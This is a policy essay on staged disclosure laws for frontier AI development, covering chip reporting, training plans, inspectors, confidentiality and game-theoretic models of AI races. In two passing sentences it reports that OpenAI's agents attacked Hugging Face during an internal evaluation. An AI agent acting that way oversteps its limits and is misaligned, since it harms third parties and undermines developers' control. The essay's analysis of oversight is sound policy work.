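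The results, published on 5 November, disclosed three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September and the third in September or October. The public learned of them between a few weeks and four months later, though no law required the disclosure. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

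METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A regulator who monitored only Anthropic's chips might therefore have missed the acceleration.

The public can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. That worry is reasonable, and a regulator could address it by reading the full version in confidence.

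METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the company's report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners have legal powers, and banks don't choose them. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators raises doubts about the evaluators' independence.

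### Signed statements and resident inspectors

A cheaper measure, suggested by Scher, is for high-risk organisations to periodically submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no prohibited research is under way or planned. He compares this to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false ones.

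A disclosure law could use the same method. The head of computing, the finance chief and three senior researchers might certify each quarter that they had reported every cluster and training run above the threshold. The signatories would have to be people who would know whether the statement was true, and the company shouldn't be free to pick five loyal executives. Scher thinks a highly competent adversary could defeat the method. But a false statement would be a clear breach that other employees could report, and each signatory would have a personal reason to check before signing.

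For more certainty, the government could put its own inspectors on site. Scher cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. It has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector at an AI company would need access to records of what all the company's clusters are doing, including rented ones, because working at one data centre would reveal little about chips elsewhere. As a less intrusive alternative, Scher suggests that companies keep records of their computing work, code changes and meetings, and produce them when inspectors ask. Those records would be weaker evidence, because a dishonest company could leave things out.

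Nuclear inspectors know where every plant is because nobody can lawfully build one without a licence, but AI developers need no licence to buy chips. The accord covers only the six companies that agreed to it, which leaves out Chinese developers, Safe Superintelligence and unknown start-ups. Even at those six, an auditor could miss a cluster held by an undisclosed affiliate.

International inspectors could have broader access if governments agreed to something like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state and gives that state no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. A state requesting an inspection would also have to know which facility to name.

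## How staged disclosure would perform in four cases, and what it would cost

The AI disclosure laws in force impose no duties on a developer before it plans its main training run, so until then inspectors and whistleblowers have no disclosure duty to hold it to. Staged disclosure would add reporting duties that begin when a developer buys chips and grow as the project moves to training, internal use and release. None of the federal bills described earlier covers every stage, but published proposals contain the parts of a complete scheme.

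The earliest part of staged disclosure comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on existing and planned clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s). The examples below use a lower threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) and count all the chips a developer owns or rents, wherever they are. Commerce proposed neither change. A developer below the lower threshold would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants the US government to keep track of sales of American chips. Officials could then compare developers' reports with those sales.

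Before the main run, the developer would file a training plan. Amodei's outline calls for a risk assessment at that point, and Scher lists pre-registration and review of research plans among the measures an international agreement could impose on known developers. The examples assume that the plan includes the run's size and dates and is due 30 days before the run starts.

The examples assume that a developer must send a notice within four business days of changing the use of a tenth of its compute, such as by moving chips from serving customers to training. This rule draws on two proposals but goes further than either. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would tell the government every quarter how far AI had automated their research, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, and would report any material change within four business days.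 ARI adapted this from the quarterly and urgent reports that public companies file with the SEC. IFP would like companies to publish how they split their compute between initial training, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers, but it advises against a legal mandate.

The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test a model before a developer uses it internally, and ARI counts internal use as deployment. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research.

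| Stage | What the developer reports | Where the idea comes from | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large purchases and leases, made or planned | Commerce's 2024 proposal | Regulator |
| Training plan | Size, dates and expected risks of the run | Amodei's outline, Scher | Regulator |
| Division of compute | Large shifts between customers, research and training | ARI, IFP | Regulator; the public sees industry totals |
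| Main run | Progress, every quarter | Commerce's 2024 proposal | Regulator |
| Internal use | First use, test results, catastrophic risks | SAFE AI Act draft, ARI, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | Regulator; other governments if the risk could cross borders |
| Release | Test results and safety documents | EU and Californian law, ARI | Everyone |

Sharing reports with other governments has a legal basis in Europe. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows European regulators to share such information. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

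ARI would apply its rules to a developer that has started a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. There is no revenue test, so the rules could cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue. The spending threshold is also consistent with the price of compute, since renting chips for one such run costs $105–210 million. But the duties begin only when the run starts, so requiring developers to report chip purchases before then would need a separate trigger.

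### Four build-ups

The timings in these examples depend on shared assumptions. Every main run lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation. The developer starts using the model internally on the day training ends and releases it 90 days later, so the run starts 190 days before release. Any developer that files does so honestly and on the last permitted day. New York's law is fully in force.

| Developer | Compute | When it gets the chips | Main run |
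|---|---|---|---|
| Established US laboratory | 1.74 million H100-equivalents, half of them serving customers; it moves 435,000 of those to training | 250 days before release | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| New US company with billions in funding and no revenue | 50,000 H100s rented from three cloud providers, 30,000 of them for the main run | 370 days before release | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chinese company under US export controls | 80,000 H100-equivalents rented from one operator in Malaysia | 370 days before release | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
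| Secret state project | 100,000 H100-equivalents at its own site | 280 days before training ends | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Both American companies are based in California and intend to sell their models in Europe. The Chinese company sells only in China. The state project never releases its model, is not American or European, and has signed no agreement that limits AI. The laboratory's total is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

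| Developer | First report under today's rules | First report under the staged scheme | Who could expose a missing or false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | EU notice of the run, 176 days before release | Notice that chips have changed use, 244 days before release | Its staff, an auditor with access to cluster records, or a cloud provider if it rents the chips |
| New company | EU notice of the run, 176 days before release | Quarterly chip report, about 280 days before release | The cloud providers, if an authority combines their records |
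| Chinese company | Supplier's licence application, more than 370 days before release | The same application; nothing from the developer | Insiders, lenders, or officials who check the operator's customers |
| State project | None | None | Spies, defectors or satellite analysts |

In its European notice, the laboratory would state that the model was going to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would not have to disclose that the run was 150 times that size or that the chips had been serving customers two months earlier. American officials would hear later still, because California's quarterly summary of risks from internal use could arrive as late as the day of release. Under the staged scheme, an American regulator would learn that the chips had been moved 68 days before the current deadline for notifying Brussels, and would have the training plan a month before the run began.

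If the laboratory wanted the model only for its own research, it might not have to notify Brussels. The scheme's deadlines would be the same, because they don't depend on a plan to sell the model. They would also give more reliable warning as clusters grow. With 435,000 H100s, the laboratory would pass 10²⁶ FLOP within a week, so a developer that stopped there could finish before a notice due two weeks after the start. The scheme would still give 30 days' warning, because its deadline is set before the run starts.

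The new company would gain the most from today's gaps. It has no revenue, so California would require no quarterly summaries and New York no registration, and no American authority would receive anything until release. Commerce's original proposal would have covered its main run but not its chips, because no single cluster comes near 101,000 H100s. The lower threshold and the combined count are therefore essential here. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests also reaching such a company by reversing changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting, and by adding AI sections to the reports. These reports would inform investors about a company's AI strategy and risks, but would also reveal them to its competitors.

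The Chinese company's build-up triggers the earliest report, because the November 2026 export rule already requires its supplier to get a licence before delivering chips for so large a rental. The licence application would name the customer and the capacity, but it would not include a training plan, and no notice of internal use would follow. The example assumes that Commerce grants the licence; a refusal would end the lawful build-up. An American staged scheme would add nothing, since it could not bind a Chinese developer renting in Malaysia, but Malaysia could impose its own scheme on data centres in its territory.

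The state project has no duty to report under either system. Even if a private American company had owned it, the same cluster would have been just under Commerce's original threshold. Only an agreement between governments could create a duty to report, and even then other states would have to find the site.

The scheme would close a gap in what the law requires of the two American companies and leave the other two cases as they are. It would do much less about false reports. If the laboratory didn't mention the 435,000 chips, the regulator would depend on the same employees and auditors as today. A new company that lied about its rentals would run a greater risk of being caught, because three independent suppliers would hold the true figures. In the Chinese company's case, the supplier itself might be misled about its customer, and the suspicions about Megaspeed took longer to become public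 than this whole build-up would last.

ARI's plan gives a regulator some ways to follow up a suspicion. Developers would have to keep internal records, and the government could examine a company when a filing, an incident or a whistleblower gave it cause. Developers would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the records, but not for honest mistakes they corrected themselves.

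### Trade secrets and the spies' file

A rival could learn from a laboratory's filings when the next large run would start, how big it would be, and whether the laboratory was prioritizing reinforcement learning. IFP considers such worries manageable because every frontier company in the United States and China probably knows the main technical measures of AI progress already, so publishing them would hardly change the competitive balance. It also thinks the public interest in information about a particular company's automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

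ARI would avoid most of the problem by keeping filings confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report that combines the companies' figures. But combined figures give less protection when few companies report, and Commerce expected no more than 15 to report under its 2024 rule. If one rival held most of the remaining compute, a company could closely estimate that rival's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

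Ranges would help with publication. A statement that a developer has between 30,000 and 100,000 H100s shows that it could perform between 1.0 and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But ranges would work badly in the confidential filing. A developer with 90,000 chips could leave out 50,000 and stay in the same range, so comparing the filing with suppliers' records would not reveal the omission. It seems better to give the regulator exact numbers and everyone else ranges.

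The regulator's file would then be worth stealing, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which sites to watch and when a valuable model would exist. Governments have lost more sensitive records than these. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. ARI would require security to match the sensitivity of the filings, which is sensible but hard to achieve. Collecting less information would be a better protection. None of the stages requires a developer to hand over model weights, code or a description of its methods, and the regulator could store site addresses separately from training plans. Cloud providers and lenders already have much of the remaining information, so the new danger comes mainly from putting it in one place.

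### Small firms and large governments

The burden on small companies should be light if the thresholds stay high. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs $130–260 million, so spending $1 million on compliance would add less than 1% to a company's compute bill. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, no more than 5,000 companies could each hold 10,000, and the real number must be far lower because a few companies own most of the chips. A university with a few hundred chips would never have to file. But legislators might have to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, which would increase the burden.

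Staged disclosure would also require staff to read the reports. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, though these would cover more than reviewing disclosures. The $84 million is less than the lowest cost estimate for a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

 

Guarding against officials who misuse what they learn would be harder. They could pass a company's plans to a favoured competitor, trade shares on them, or use them to pressure a developer they disliked. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, a regulator with earlier knowledge could interfere earlier. IFP makes this risk one of its tests for any new policy, and warns against an apparatus that could concentrate power in a small set of companies. Baker and colleagues say that verification without restraint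 could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

ARI would answer this by putting limits in the statute. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. No developer could be punished for a truthful disclosure alone. These limits offer less protection against a quiet leak than against what officials do openly.

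Some developers would accept part of this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI measure that process and would override state AI laws.

### Could disclosure speed up a race?

A company that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety work to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that more information usually makes a race more dangerous.

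In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice, under three conditions:

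- With no information, teams don't know even their own capability. Each chooses s = μ/(en).
- With private information, a team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take the most risk.
- With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With that much safety, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake.

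In each case s stops at 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Real laboratories have a fair idea of their own capability, so a disclosure law could at most move them from private to public information. When enmity is total and capability matters a lot, that move nearly triples the risk, from 8% to 23%. Under private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, which is unlikely. Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, even if both are strong. But when enmity is lower and cutting corners gives a large advantage,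 public information reduces the risk, from 56% to 42% in one case. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The percentages illustrate the model and forecast nothing. Its most questionable assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with an element of luck. Two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety,

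chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

Public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the ranking switches at m = 6. Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they learn they are close. In a less decisive race, cutting safety slightly adds little to a state's chance of winning, so close rivals have less reason to do it. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

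Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI development is. Companies such as DeepSeek have followed the leaders easily, which suggests that a small lead matters little. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few weeks could matter enormously, and public disclosure would become more dangerous just when governments most wanted information.

### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. With accurate information, it might have felt less need to hurry. In the case of Sputnik, information made the United States hurry more. The Soviet launch in October 1957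 revealed that the race was close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race, which fits the prediction for close competitors with private information. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which many states that know they are far behind choose not to compete. Four selected cases can't test a model, and each has other explanations. South Africa's secrecy also kept the outside world from responding to a real danger. The missile case is the most useful for thinking about disclosure, because the trouble came from a boast that nobody could check. A company's claims about an unreleased model could mislead its competitors in the same way.

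### The case for letting rivals check

In both of these models, each side chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that level, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

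If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can restrain themselves without government intervention, because each would rather pause than lose everything. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, restraint becomes harder to sustain. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts.

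Suppose developing safely halves a firm's speed. A firm that secretly raced for six months would be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival noticed. If the rival found out after one month, the lead would be only two weeks, which might not be worth the risk. The model also assumes that a hidden capability does no damage before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so concealment is probably more dangerous than the model implies.

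In this model, firms hold back because they fear a disaster that would hurt them. So disclosure would do little to slow firms that thought the risk was small or expected others to bear most of the harm.

Together, the models imply that the effect of a report depends on who receives it. Competitors learn nothing from a confidential filing, so each company's information stays private and the filing shouldn't speed up the race unless it leaks. But it also doesn't reassure them. A regulator could do that by publishing a single fact, such as that no company had started a training run above an agreed size. Competitors would learn that the others were keeping to the limit without learning who was close behind whom. This would work only for companies whose filings the regulator could check, and a statement that turned out to be wrong would do more harm than no statement.

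Governments have no common regulator that could make such a statement. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't confirm that others are doing the same, because doing so alone could put them at a disadvantage. They suggest that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a breach in itself, so that a state could not gain by leaving its compliance in doubt.

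Information about chips also can't show what a government would do with a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, and the rival has to decide how to act before it finds out. The rival could use an accurate count of 100,000 chips to estimate how soon the advantage might arrive, but would need other evidence to judge whether the state could be trusted with it.
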